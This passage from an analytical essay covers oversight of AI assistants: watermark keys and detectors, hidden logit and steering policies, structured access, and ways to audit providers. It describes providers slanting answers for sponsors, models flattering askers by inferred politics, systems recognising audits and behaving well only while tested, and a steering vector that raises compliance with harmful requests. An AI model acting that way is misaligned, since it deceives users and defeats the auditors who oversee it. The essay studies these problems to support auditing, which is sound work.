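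Pixel Envy also objects that a grey background and the word "Sponsored" barely separate an ad from an answer, and recalls how Google's ads gradually lost their coloured background. Designers can test whether people notice and understand such labels. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that when the EU tested its icons for AI content on users in several countries, versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear. This supports OpenAI's use of a plain word, though it doesn't show whether people notice the word where OpenAI has put it.

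### How much a provider should publish

Paid recommendations are only one kind of runtime policy, and publishing every policy in full would do some harm. A competitor could copy a steering vector that took months to find. Someone seeking dangerous instructions could study the exact rule that blocks them and look for wording that gets around it. Publishing a watermark's key would make the watermark easier to remove or fake.

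Full publication would also do little to inform ordinary readers, who tend to skip long notices. For *The biggest lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. The network's terms of service required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and about 98 per cent of the students missed this clause. A complete list of logit rules and steering vectors would be harder to read than those terms.

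Defenders of disclosure can answer both objections by separating what the public sees from what auditors see. Users would see a sentence or two about any policy that favours someone, when it affects an answer. Auditors would see the policy itself, under a duty of confidence. The Code's labels for published AI content already work somewhat like the notices to users. They must be recognisable at first exposure without a click, and one version of the EU icon has a second, interactive layer with more information.

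Camargo proposes a "deployment manifest" for the confidential part. The provider would publish a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for each part of the system, including the weights, the hidden instructions and the logit rules. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, but nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. Authorised auditors could then confirm that the system they examined in March was still running in June, without the provider revealing its policies to competitors. The provider would need to mix random text into a very short rule, such as "add 2 to the logit for this brand", before hashing it. Otherwise, a competitor could guess likely rules and compare the fingerprints.

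A short public summary can still be too vague to be useful. "We may adjust responses to improve your experience" could describe either a safety filter or a secret sponsorship. Auditors could require that a reader be able to predict from the summary which way the policy moves the answers. "We aim for balanced answers" would fail this test, but "Laptop makers pay us to recommend them more often" would pass, as would the engineer's notice about consumer protection.

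Even under this standard, auditors who examined only the finished system would miss a hand-picked watermark key, because the summary "we mark our text so that others can identify it" would seem complete. They would also need the records of how the company chose the key.

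## The view that restricted access should decide

Defenders of disclosure accept that auditors may see a provider's logit rules and key records while the public sees only a summary. For people who think restricted access should decide, the main question is who sees and controls these things. They consider a watermark or steering vector acceptable as long as only suitable people can use it and somebody supervises them.

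Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, named the general idea in *Structured Access* (2022). At the time, developers mostly debated whether to publish a new model or keep it to themselves. Shevlane proposed that they keep the model on their own computers and let others use it through a service that can refuse requests, record how people use the model and cut off a customer who misuses it. A developer loses these powers once others have their own copy. Shevlane was concerned with dangerous capabilities in general, but the same reasoning applies to marking and steering, where a provider can share or withhold four things.

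| Access to | What the holder can do | Strongest reason to limit it | What the limit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the key | test any text privately, and imitate the mark | forgers could make text seem to come from the assistant | outsiders can't repeat the provider's tests |
| the detector | ask whether a text carries the mark | people may act on wrong or misread results | people accused on its evidence can't check it |
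| the steering controls | push answers toward a tone, product or opinion | a business could slant answers that its customers trust | businesses lose harmless adjustments too |
| the weights | steer the model in any way, and leave out the mark | nobody can recall a published model | outsiders can't study the model's internals |

### Keys

The case for secrecy is strongest for the watermark key. Anyone who has it can test texts without the provider knowing, and can write text that fits the watermark's pattern. Someone who wanted to embarrass Anthropic could produce an offensive leaflet that carries Claude's watermark.

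A developer can publish a watermarking method and still keep the key secret. When Google published its SynthID-Text code in 2024, it told developers in the documentation to choose their own keys and store them privately, because anyone who obtained the keys could reproduce the watermark. OpenAI also plans to release its textGrain watermark as open source, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*.

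A provider can also publish part of the key material. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, describe a watermark from Meta that uses two keys, one of which the provider can make public:

1. For each token the model could write next, each key produces a number that looks like a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. The program adds the two numbers and divides by √2, which gives a number from the same bell curve.
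3. It mixes in fresh random noise, so that people who ask the same question can get different answers. A strength setting, ρ (rho), runs from 0, where the keys have no influence, to 1, where they decide everything.
4. It uses the results to choose a token by the Gumbel-max method.

The provider's detector uses both keys, so the split doesn't weaken its signal. A detector with only the public key gets a weaker signal, because the numbers it computes have a correlation of ρ/√2, instead of ρ, with those used to choose the words. The amount of text needed for a given level of confidence grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so the public would need about twice as much text as the provider. If a forger used the public key to make text that passed the public test, the provider would be able to detect the forgery with the private key.

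Sander and colleagues also suggest giving each verifying organisation its own key. If one newspaper's key leaked, the other organisations' tests would still work. But each key's correlation shrinks as more keys are added. With ten keys, each organisation would need about ten times as much text as the provider, or 2,000 tokens instead of 200.

A public key would also let outsiders check for the hand-picked bias described earlier, by working out which brands the key makes more likely in common sentences. But they could rule out bias only in the public key, so a provider that wanted to help its sponsor could still choose a private key with that bias.

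### Who can run the detectors

Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply. Businesses can also apply if they have to check marks on their own Claude output to meet legal duties. Anthropic says it plans to widen access over time. For now, the public can use a free tool that reads the signed metadata in files but doesn't test text.

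Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI is turning textGrain on in the EU for eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding assistant. Customers anywhere who build on OpenAI's models can turn it on for selected models, but it is off by default. Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, and OpenAI decides case by case. The detector reports whether it found an OpenAI mark and does not identify the user or show the conversation. Anyone can check images and audio with OpenAI's public tool.

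Google lets any developer use its published code to mark text and train a detector. The documentation describes three options: keep the detector private, let others query it through a service, or release it. In May 2025, Google announced a detector portal for text from its own models. It opened the portal first to a small group of testers, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. According to the writing service Vappingo, Google's public check in the Gemini app covers images, video and audio but not pasted text.

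All three companies let the public check pictures more freely than prose. The EU's Code of Practice permits this only as an exception. Normally, if the public may come across a system's output, the public must be able to use the detector. Bontcheva and colleagues allow signatories to restrict detectors for free-form text to the extent that those detectors are less reliable and may mislead people. Signatories must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, and they may keep the restriction only until more reliable detectors become standard. The European Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to comply with the AI Act, so signatories can rely on this exception.

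The Code also limits what a provider can do with its position as the owner of the detector:

- Detection is free. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if their detector is costly to run, but not if the user is a regulator, journalist, researcher or one of the other groups the Code lists.
- The provider must delete a submitted text immediately after testing it. A summary in the National Law Review notes that the first draft had no such rule. Without it, a newspaper that tested a leaked memo would be handing the memo to an AI company.
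- Users can download a signed record of the result, with a time and a fingerprint of the text.
- A provider that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still recognises old marks. If it stops offering detection altogether, it must give the detector to the authorities.

These rules help a school more than they help a student it accuses of cheating. The school can apply for access as an educational organisation. The student can ask for the signed record, which would prove that the school got that result for that text, but she has no comparable right to run the test herself or to try it on essays she wrote without help.

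Someone with an essay of unknown origin also has to decide which company's detector to use. Anthropic points out that its key can't provide any information about text from another company's model. If a school tried ten independent detectors, each of which wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked texts, a human-written essay would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together. One option is a readable "signpost" in the content identifying which detector to use, which would avoid most of those extra tests.

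### Do the errors justify the limits?

OpenAI says it limits access to its detector partly because the detector makes errors, Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch* reports. In OpenAI's tests on answers to ordinary questions, the detector caught about 80 per cent of marked passages of 200 tokens and 95 per cent of those with 400 tokens, when set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked passages. It caught far fewer marked passages in subjects such as mathematics. In a separate test on 400-token passages, changing a tenth of the words cut the detection rate from about 92 per cent to 66 per cent, and changing a quarter cut it to 17 per cent.

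The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many of the tested passages are watermarked. Suppose a school tests 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, and 10 per cent are watermarked. The detector catches 800 of the 1,000 watermarked passages and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 others, so about 10 per cent of its flags are wrong. If only 1 per cent are watermarked, it catches 80 and wrongly flags 99, so about 55 per cent of its flags are wrong. The table adds longer and edited passages, assuming the false-positive rate stays at 1 per cent.

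| Passages tested (10,000) | Share marked | Marked and flagged | Unmarked but flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 10% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 200 tokens | 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 400 tokens | 10% | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 400 tokens | 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 400 tokens, a quarter of words changed | 10% | 170 | 90 | 35% |
| 400 tokens, a quarter of words changed | 1% | 17 | 99 | 85% |

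Longer passages barely improve the figures because they don't reduce the number of false flags, which come from unmarked text. An honest student who submits ten essays in a year has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

These figures support OpenAI's caution about large-scale screening. Search Engine Journal quotes the company's 2024 remark that even a low error rate produces many false positives when applied to large volumes of text. The figures are a weaker reason for refusing a person who wants to check a single text. At 200 tokens, a flag multiplies the odds that a text is marked by 80, the ratio of the 80 per cent detection rate to the 1 per cent false positive rate. If a reader thinks there is an even chance that a product review came from ChatGPT, a flag should make her about 99 per cent sure that it carries OpenAI's mark. The organisations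 that now have access are also the ones most likely to test thousands of texts that nobody had reason to suspect.

The restriction can still be sensible, because members of the public might test everything they read and treat each flag as proof. But a provider could prevent much of that by capping the number of tests and explaining how the meaning of a flag depends on how likely the reader already thought a watermark was. It could also require stronger evidence before flagging a text. Sander and colleagues ran their own version of textGrain on an open-weight model and, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, caught about 89 per cent of marked 200-token answers. At those rates, a school that tested 10,000 passages, 1 per cent of them marked, would get about 89 correct flags and 10 false ones.

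OpenAI's detector may not do as well in practice. The rate in that experiment fell to 67 per cent with speculative decoding, a common time-saving method in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The mark tends to weaken where the large model replaces a draft. A version of speculative decoding designed for textGrain brought the rate back to 84 per cent but accepted fewer drafted tokens. Sander and colleagues work on a competing watermark, and their figures come from a different model than OpenAI's, so the results aren't directly comparable. Even at 67 per cent, only about 13 per cent of the school's flags would be wrong, compared with 55 per cent before.

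Outside researchers with the right access might also improve the detector. OpenAI's published test adds up a score for each token. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, when a fixed share of the mark survives, this test's rate of missed marks falls more slowly than it could as texts get longer. They propose another test that uses the same scores and achieves the fastest possible fall. The proof concerns how errors shrink with length, so it doesn't show how much detection would improve for a 200-token essay. To measure that on real ChatGPT text, researchers would need the token scores or the key, not just a service that reports whether it found a mark.

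Providers have other reasons for limiting access. The Code recognises that uncontrolled use of a detector could compromise the security of the mark. According to the technology journalist Tarantola, OpenAI similarly feared that developers would reverse-engineer its earlier watermark. OpenAI also had a commercial worry, because almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users in a company survey said they would use the service less if it had a watermark. A company that could lose customers this way has a reason to keep detection rare even if the errors disappear.

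### Controls that customers can use

The person who steers an assistant may not work for the company that made the model. Many businesses build assistants on models they rent from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the provider decides which controls they get.

For years, OpenAI's service has offered a setting called logit bias for some of its models. A customer names a token and a number between −100 and 100, and the program adds the number to that token's logit. An extreme number effectively bans the token or forces it. The setting has harmless uses, such as making a model answer only "yes" or "no". But the range also allows the sponsor's bonus of 2 for "reliable", which raised that word's chance from 50 to 88 per cent. A business that rented the model for a shopping assistant could add that bonus without telling shoppers. Anthropic's service has let customers adjust how random the word choices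 are, but hasn't offered a control for particular tokens.

Fewer companies let customers control a model's activations. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, launched a service in December 2024 that let customers turn features up or down in Meta's open-weight Llama models. The makers of the largest closed assistants have generally kept such controls for their own staff. Anthropic let the public talk to a steered model, Golden Gate Claude, but chose the feature and its strength itself.

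This caution is reasonable because a steering vector can change behaviour unrelated to its target, and a business that rents a model can rarely test for such side effects as thoroughly as the developer can. Customer controls can also interfere with watermarking. Anthropic warns that text from one older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes certain sampling settings.

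A ban on numerical controls would still leave the business free to use a hidden instruction. Shevlane's approach offers more here because the provider receives the instruction or logit setting with every request. The provider can search for bonuses on brand names, ask the business to explain them, and close its account if it misleads shoppers. But the provider would need to be willing to police paying customers and read instructions that some of them regard as trade secrets.

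### Models that anyone can download

Supervision of this kind ends when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run a steered, unmarked copy behind a website with any name they like. The developer can withhold the weights of later models but can't withdraw the copies people already have.

The Code normally requires signatories to prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, but for free and open-source models they need only mention such a ban as good practice in the documentation. The Code also encourages all model developers to build watermarking into the model or its software, which helps businesses that want to comply. A guide from Brookings, an American research institute, concludes that watermarking will mainly help with text from popular models and be of limited use where the stakes are high.

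Restrictions on the big assistants may also push people toward unmarked ones. Analysts at the research firm Gartner, quoted in Information Age, expect the new marking rules to increase the use of AI tools that employers haven't approved. An employee who wants to hide that a machine wrote her report might switch to a small open-weight model on her own laptop.

On the other hand, open weights let people avoid a provider's hidden steering. A buyer who distrusts a commercial assistant's recommendations can put the same question to a model she runs herself. Open weights also make research possible. The studies of activation watermarks, factual errors and steering directions described earlier all used open-weight models, because researchers needed access to the activations or had to change how the model selected words. If every developer had kept its weights private, almost everything the public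 knows about these techniques would have come from the companies that use them commercially.

Access limits are weakest against a small operator who wants to mislead a few thousand visitors with a steered open model. They can do more about a service with hundreds of millions of users, where a slight slant has the largest total effect, but that service's own provider sets the limits.

### The provider keeps full access

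A provider that follows Shevlane's advice perfectly still has the key, the detector, the controls and the weights, which are all it needs to carry out the sponsor's laptop policy. Every limit on outsiders' access also reduces the number of people who could discover the policy. The limits can therefore keep customers and strangers from misusing the system while making it easier for the company to misuse it.

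The best-documented insider case concerns Grok, xAI's assistant on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. According to xAI, somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, so that it would give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said that the change violated its policies and that the person had bypassed its normal review. It did not name the person, but it promised measures to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, which implies that an insider was responsible.

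The case shows that one person could alter what a widely used assistant told the public about politics, despite a review process meant to prevent this. The change was to a system prompt, so the case is not evidence of how well activation steering works. People noticed within hours because the replies were so out of place. If the same person had instead raised the odds of certain words only in answers about South Africa, users would have had much less to notice. xAI is the only source for how the change happened.

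xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, adding checks on changes and setting up a team to monitor answers around the clock. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which it said had made Grok echo extremist posts by users for about 16 hours. By xAI's account this was an accident, but it happened after the company had begun to publish the prompts. Published prompts also wouldn't reveal a steering vector or a logit rule.

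The word "unauthorised" matters in xAI's account because, if the company's managers had approved the same instruction, nobody would have broken an access rule, yet users would have received the same replies. A rule about who may steer an assistant can stop a rogue employee, but it can't by itself show that a company's own decision was illegitimate.

### Approvals, logs and auditors

Defenders of access limits reply that the limits should bind the provider too. Banks already stop a single employee from both requesting and approving a large payment. A provider could handle changes to its runtime policy in a similar way:

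1. An engineer who wants to change an instruction, vector or logit rule writes down what the change is for and tests its effect on the answers.
2. A second person, whose pay doesn't depend on sales, approves or rejects it.
3. The software that runs the assistant refuses any setting that lacks this approval.
4. It records every change in a tamper-evident log of the kind Camargo proposes, with a copy held outside the company.
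5. Outside auditors read the log, interview staff and compare the assistant's answers with and without each policy.

The third step might have stopped the Grok change, since the person who made it would have had to defeat the software as well as skip a review. The first three steps do nothing to stop a policy that the company's leaders want. The safeguard against such a policy has to be the log and the auditors, which make the decision visible to someone who doesn't answer to those leaders.

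A log also covers only what happens inside the logged system. An engineer could test a million watermark keys on a separate computer and record her favorite as if she had picked it at random. Auditors would have trouble detecting this from the records, which is another reason to draw keys from a public source of random numbers. Logs can create privacy risks too. If a provider steers different users by different amounts, a complete record would show which people it considered easy to persuade.

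Today's access programmes don't give auditors what they would need. A researcher approved by Anthropic or OpenAI can learn that a text probably came from the company's assistant, but not whether the company slanted it. The Code requires providers to document and test their marks and to cooperate with the authorities, but these duties concern whether the marking works.

The choice of auditor matters as much as the auditor's powers. OpenAI decides which researchers may use its detector, and a company that chose its auditors the same way could avoid the most critical ones. The Code's rule for detectors is a better model because it names groups that must have access and forbids charging them for it. Regulators could give accredited auditors a similar right to inspect runtime policies.

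Providers can let more people inspect steering rules and still keep the protection that access limits provide. An auditor has to read the rules and test their effects, but doesn't need permission to change them in the assistant the public uses. The main added risk is a leak, which could expose a safety filter or a trade secret, and providers already accept that risk with their own employees. The auditor would still depend on a log written by the provider's software, and would need technical proof, such as an attestation, that the logged settings produced the answers.

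## The view that technical checks should decide

People who think technical checks should decide want outsiders to be able to test language models the way an inspector tests a petrol pump. She fills a can of known size and compares the amount with the reading on the pump, so she doesn't have to rely on the owner's honesty.

Supporters of technical checks argue that the other three approaches all depend on trusting the provider. A purpose rule relies on the provider's records, a disclosure rule relies on the provider telling the truth, and access limits rely on a log that the provider's own software writes. If any qualified outsider could verify what an assistant does, nobody would have to trust the provider's motives or promises. Verification would also catch unintended slants, such as flattery learned in training.

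A litre has a legal definition, though, and nobody has defined how often an assistant should recommend a particular laptop. Most outsiders can also test only the assistant's answers, which limits what they can learn about how the provider produced them.

### Two systems with the same answers

Camargo calls this limit the Inference Attribution Problem. His short proof starts from the result described earlier, that a provider can use logit scores to turn a model's probabilities into any others over the same tokens. If P(w) is the original probability of a token w and Q(w) is the wanted one, the score with λ set to 1 is:

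score(w) = ln(Q(w) / P(w))

Adding a score to a logit multiplies the token's probability by e raised to that score, which here is Q(w)/P(w). The new probability is therefore

P(w) × Q(w) / P(w) = Q(w)

These probabilities already add up to one, so the usual rescaling changes nothing. A second model could learn the probabilities Q in training and run without any policy. The two systems would then have the same probability of giving any particular answer, so nobody could tell them apart by asking questions, however many they asked.

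In the sponsor's laptop policy, a bonus of 2 raised the chance of "reliable" from 50 to 88 per cent. Another company's model might have been trained on so many glowing reviews that it produces "reliable" 88 per cent of the time without a bonus. A tester who measures 88 per cent can't tell from that figure which system she is using.

This result is about the causes of a harmful slant, but the slant itself can be measured without knowing its cause. The shopper gets the same bad advice from either system, and a law based on effects could apply to both. The cause matters more under a law that requires intent, and when choosing a remedy, since a provider can delete a logit rule in minutes but may need months to retrain a model.

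The proof also shows only that a matching policy exists. To imitate a differently trained model on every subject, the provider would have to change the scores with every sentence, and would more or less need the other model to compute them. A crude policy is easier to recognise because, for example, a fixed bonus of 2 would multiply the odds of "reliable" by the same factor in laptop reviews, job references and train timetables, which training would be unlikely to do. Camargo accepts that extra information, such as token probabilities or a reference copy of the model, can narrow down the possible causes.

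A watermark key is extra information of this kind, since its holder can confirm a mark that others can't. But the key holder learns only that the pattern is present, not which part of the system produced it. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, mention earlier work in which researchers trained a new model on a watermarked model's output. A model that learns the pattern this way carries it in its weights.

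### Asking mirrored questions

Camargo suggests measuring commercial slant by asking an assistant many times to compare brand A with brand B, and equally often B with A. The auditor counts how often each brand wins across both orders, so that any advantage from being named first cancels out.

Phan, Kim and colleagues applied a similar idea to politics in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). They paired subjects with similar roles on opposite sides, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and asked each model to argue for and against both. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-part critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole and offered narrower criticisms. A reader who saw only one of these answers could not compare them.

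Another language model gave the answers two scores, one for how evenly they framed the two sides and one for how helpful they were. Higher is better for both.

| Model | Even framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
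| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The last row shows that a developer can reduce this kind of slant with about 1,000 training prompts. But the researchers had rewarded that model for doing well on very similar criteria, so its lead over the commercial models is unsurprising.

The framing score measures how differently a model treated the two sides, but not which side it favoured. It also depends on the assumption that the paired subjects deserve similar treatment, which people on either side may dispute. The helpfulness score, which Phan and colleagues call a measure of consistency, is an average over single answers, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other could score the same as one that half-helped both. GPT-5.5 graded the answers, including its own, although the ranking held when other models graded them.

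The researchers also found that they often couldn't distinguish ordinary models' answers to political questions from those of a model instructed to manipulate readers while seeming neutral. This is a practical example of Camargo's problem. The resemblance is a reason to worry about the ordinary models' answers, but it isn't evidence that anyone gave those models that instruction.

### What counts as an unslanted answer

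Brand audits have a similar difficulty, because models have strong preferences that no sponsor paid for. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested models on sets of ten skincare products that differed only in name. One name was a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine were invented. If names had no effect, the models would have recommended the real brand about 10 per cent of the time, but they recommended it in all 670 trials.

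An auditor who saw that result for a paying sponsor might take it as proof of a hidden deal. Some of the preference may be sensible, since a shopper has reason to be wary of an unknown skin cream. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) traces brand preferences through the training stages of models from one lab, and reports the same outcome in 102 models from every major lab. An auditor therefore needs to compare a sponsor's brand with similar brands that don't pay, as suggested earlier for ChatGPT's advertisers.

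The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of 500 questions. The share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

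Introducing the asker as an academic auditor hardly changed the results. This fits the finding that the models usually described an asker who wasn't identified as a researcher, pollster or academic. A standard audit may therefore measure how a model answers researchers. Auditors need to pose as a wide range of users, and to expect that answers may vary with the user even if the provider has no policy of steering users differently.

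They also need to test the product people use. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand bias in AI search, tested the services that companies offer to software developers, and cautions that these may leave out hidden instructions in the consumer chat product. Such a test would miss a sponsor's policy that ran only in the public app.

### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose a fair assistant would pick each of two laptops half the time, and an auditor wants to know whether a hidden policy has raised one laptop's share to 55 per cent. With 800 answers, chance typically moves the observed share by about 1.8 points (50 divided by the square root of 800). At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the auditor raises an alarm if the share is more than 1.96 times that, or about 3.5 points, away from 50 per cent. If the true share is 55 per cent, this test will detect the shift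 about four times in five, which statisticians call 80 per cent power.

The number of answers grows with the inverse square of the shift. The last column is for an auditor who doesn't know the fair share and must also sample a reference model to estimate it.

| True share | Answers needed if the fair share is known to be 50% | Answers needed from each of two models |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 190 | 390 |
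| 55% | 780 | 1,560 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 39,200 |

About a dozen answers would be enough to detect the sponsor's original policy, with its jump from 50 to 88 per cent. Detecting a one-point shift takes about 20,000 answers, which an organisation could collect but a single customer couldn't easily.

These figures assume that the answers are independent, but a watermark with a fixed key can make the model give the same answer every time it is asked the same question. The auditor should therefore vary the wording of her questions. She should also correct for the number of comparisons, because testing 1,000 pairs of brands at the 5 per cent level would produce about 50 false alarms. Detecting a five-point shift while keeping the risk of any false alarm near 5 per cent would take about 2,400 answers per pair instead of 800.

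A provider that recognises an audit can also behave well only while the audit lasts. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could spot well-known test questions and send only those to the version of its system that it claims to run. Camargo recommends spreading an audit across paraphrases, languages, locations and accounts with different histories. That makes the audit harder to recognise and could reveal a policy that affects only some users.

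### Comparing a service with a reference model

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can put the same questions to the copy and to the public service. If both report token probabilities, a single request may reveal a difference, such as a probability of 50 per cent for "reliable" from the copy and 88 per cent from the service. A dishonest service could report the probabilities it computed before applying its policy, so the auditor should also check that words appear in its output about as often as the reported probabilities imply.

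Camargo suggests looking at where the differences occur. Small differences on every subject could come from ordinary variation in hardware or software. Differences that cluster around one company or one political question would be more suspicious, though they still wouldn't show what mechanism caused them.

The best evidence on such comparisons concerns a related deception, in which a provider secretly serves a cheaper model than the one it sells. Cai and colleagues tested ways to detect this. The hardest substitute to detect was a quantized copy of the model, which stores the weights less precisely to save money.

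| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to tell the original's text from the copy's | 49 to 52% correct, with guessing at 50% |
| Ask the model about its size or precision | under 5% success |
| Compare many answers statistically | almost no detection when the copy wrote a fifth of them |
| Compare scores on a knowledge test | 78.2% for the original of one large model, 77.8% for the copy |
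| Compare texts when both systems always take the likeliest word | services never matched a local copy exactly in 100 questions |
| Compare token probabilities | the clearest signal, but needs a reference copy and a provider that reports them |

The results look discouraging because a quantized copy writes almost exactly like the original, which makes the two hard to tell apart. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was about 98 per cent accurate at telling different models apart. An auditor looking for a sponsor's slant also knows which questions to ask, so she doesn't have to find a faint difference across all subjects.

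Text-only methods have improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that detects a substitute model by looking for answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any level of randomness. At each of 26 honest services, the test raised false alarms at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a substitute wrote 10 per cent of the answers, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The services ran open-weight models, so anyone can use the weights to calculate how likely an answer is. For a closed assistant such as ChatGPT, only the provider has the weights.

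### Finding a watermark without the key

Outsiders can sometimes discover that a service watermarks its text even though they can't read the mark. Gloaguen and colleagues designed tests for three families of watermark:

- **Green lists.** The tester asks the model to finish a sentence with a random word from a list of fruits. She varies the start of the sentence and the last few tokens separately. A green list depends only on the last few tokens, so the model's favourite fruit should change with those tokens and stay the same when only the start changes.
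- **Marks that reuse a fixed sequence of random numbers.** The tester gives the model the same opening 1,000 times and counts the different continuations. An unmarked model should write 1,000 different ones. If the key allows only 256 starting points, there should be about 251.
- **Marks that switch off when a phrase recurs.** The tester compares the model's choices the first time it meets a phrase with its choices after the phrase has recurred. If they differ, a watermark probably affected the first ones.

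In the main experiments, each test typically detected the kind of watermark it was designed for and did not flag unmarked models or models with other kinds of watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues reported that the green-list test cost under $3 and the others well under $1, at the prices of the time. They later extended their experiments to SynthID-Text, the method that Anthropic adapted.

The tests found no sign of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. Those models are now old, so the finding doesn't apply to today's marked assistants. The tests would be useful now for checking whether a company marks text where it claims not to. A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because a provider could use a new design that the tests don't cover. OpenAI's textGrain, for instance, came out after the tests.

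The fruit test could also help distinguish a green list from steering, because a policy of promoting apples would favour them whatever tokens came before. Someone could still hide a narrow slant in a genuine watermark by hand-picking its key, and the tester would have to ask about the sponsor's product to find it.

### What inspectors learn from the inside

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that a thorough audit needs more than a model's outputs. Auditors can't try every possible question, so they have to guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them. Auditors who see only outputs also can't study the parts of a system separately. If an assistant never criticises a sponsor, these auditors can't tell whether the model avoids criticism or a filter removes it.

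White-box access lets auditors look for the information behind a behaviour. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might pander to users' politics. Black-box auditors can only check whether its answers differ with the user's politics. An auditor with access to the model's activations could test whether a classifier can use them to tell if a user said she was conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably has nothing to base its pandering on. Even if it can, the auditor still has to find out whether the model uses the information.

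Weights and activations wouldn't reveal a logit rule, though, because the provider applies it after the model has finished computing. To find one, auditors need what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, meaning the code, documents, training data and deployment details around the model. To limit leaks, Casper and colleagues write, auditors could run their tests through a service that never lets them copy the weights, or work on the provider's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites.

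*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box tests as the minimum for an informative audit, because they show how the system would behave in practice. A provider could give auditors clean weights and complete documents while running a different system for the public. Black-box tests of the public service still have an important advantage here because they cover every layer at once, including any the provider left undocumented.

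### Can activations reveal steering?

A provider can make an assistant more enthusiastic about a product with a hidden instruction or a steering vector. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether the two leave different traces inside the model.

Their argument is roughly geometric. A model accepts an enormous but finite number of prompts up to its maximum length, and each one puts the activations at a point in a continuous space. Almost all of that space lies between the points. Adding a vector moves the activations, and the probability that they land exactly on another prompt's point is zero. They prove this for random vectors and for vectors made by subtracting one average from another. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost certainly differ again at the next.

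The researchers tested the idea on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. A search program could recover a prompt from its ordinary activations. When the researchers steered the model, the program found no match for any of the prompts, even for the first token, though it searched only prompts of the original length. In another experiment, they put up to 64 examples of harmful answers before a request. The model eventually stopped refusing, but the examples moved its activations further from the steered ones.

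An auditor with the model's weights, the full prompt and the live activations could therefore check for steering. She would recompute the activations from the prompt and compare them with the live ones, which would differ if a steering vector had been added. Rounding also causes small differences, so she would have to look for larger ones. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close an ordinary prompt can come to a steered state. Their theory also doesn't cover quantized models, although an experiment with one gave similar results.

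The finding doesn't help people who see only text, because different activations can lead to similar behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, a steering vector raised compliance with harmful requests from 40 to 100 per cent, and making the answer start with "Here" raised it to 98 per cent. The activation check would also miss a logit rule, which leaves the activations for the current token unchanged. If the provider built the steering vector into the weights, recomputing the activations from those weights would show no difference, so the auditor would need to know whether they were the weights the provider had declared.

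### Attestation, step by step

Attestation is meant to supply that knowledge. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program so that even the computer's owner can't read or change it while it runs. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the hardware proves which program is inside by computing a hash, or fingerprint, of the exact software loaded and signing it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker.

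Camargo would extend the signed statement to the main parts of the system that produces an answer:

R = Sign(H(weights), H(runtime policy), H(sampler), H(code), time)

H stands for the hash of each part, and the sampler is the program that draws the next word. A full system could work as follows:

1. Auditors inspect the weights, policy, sampler and code, and approve their hashes.
2. The provider loads these files into the protected part of its processors, and the hardware measures what it has loaded.
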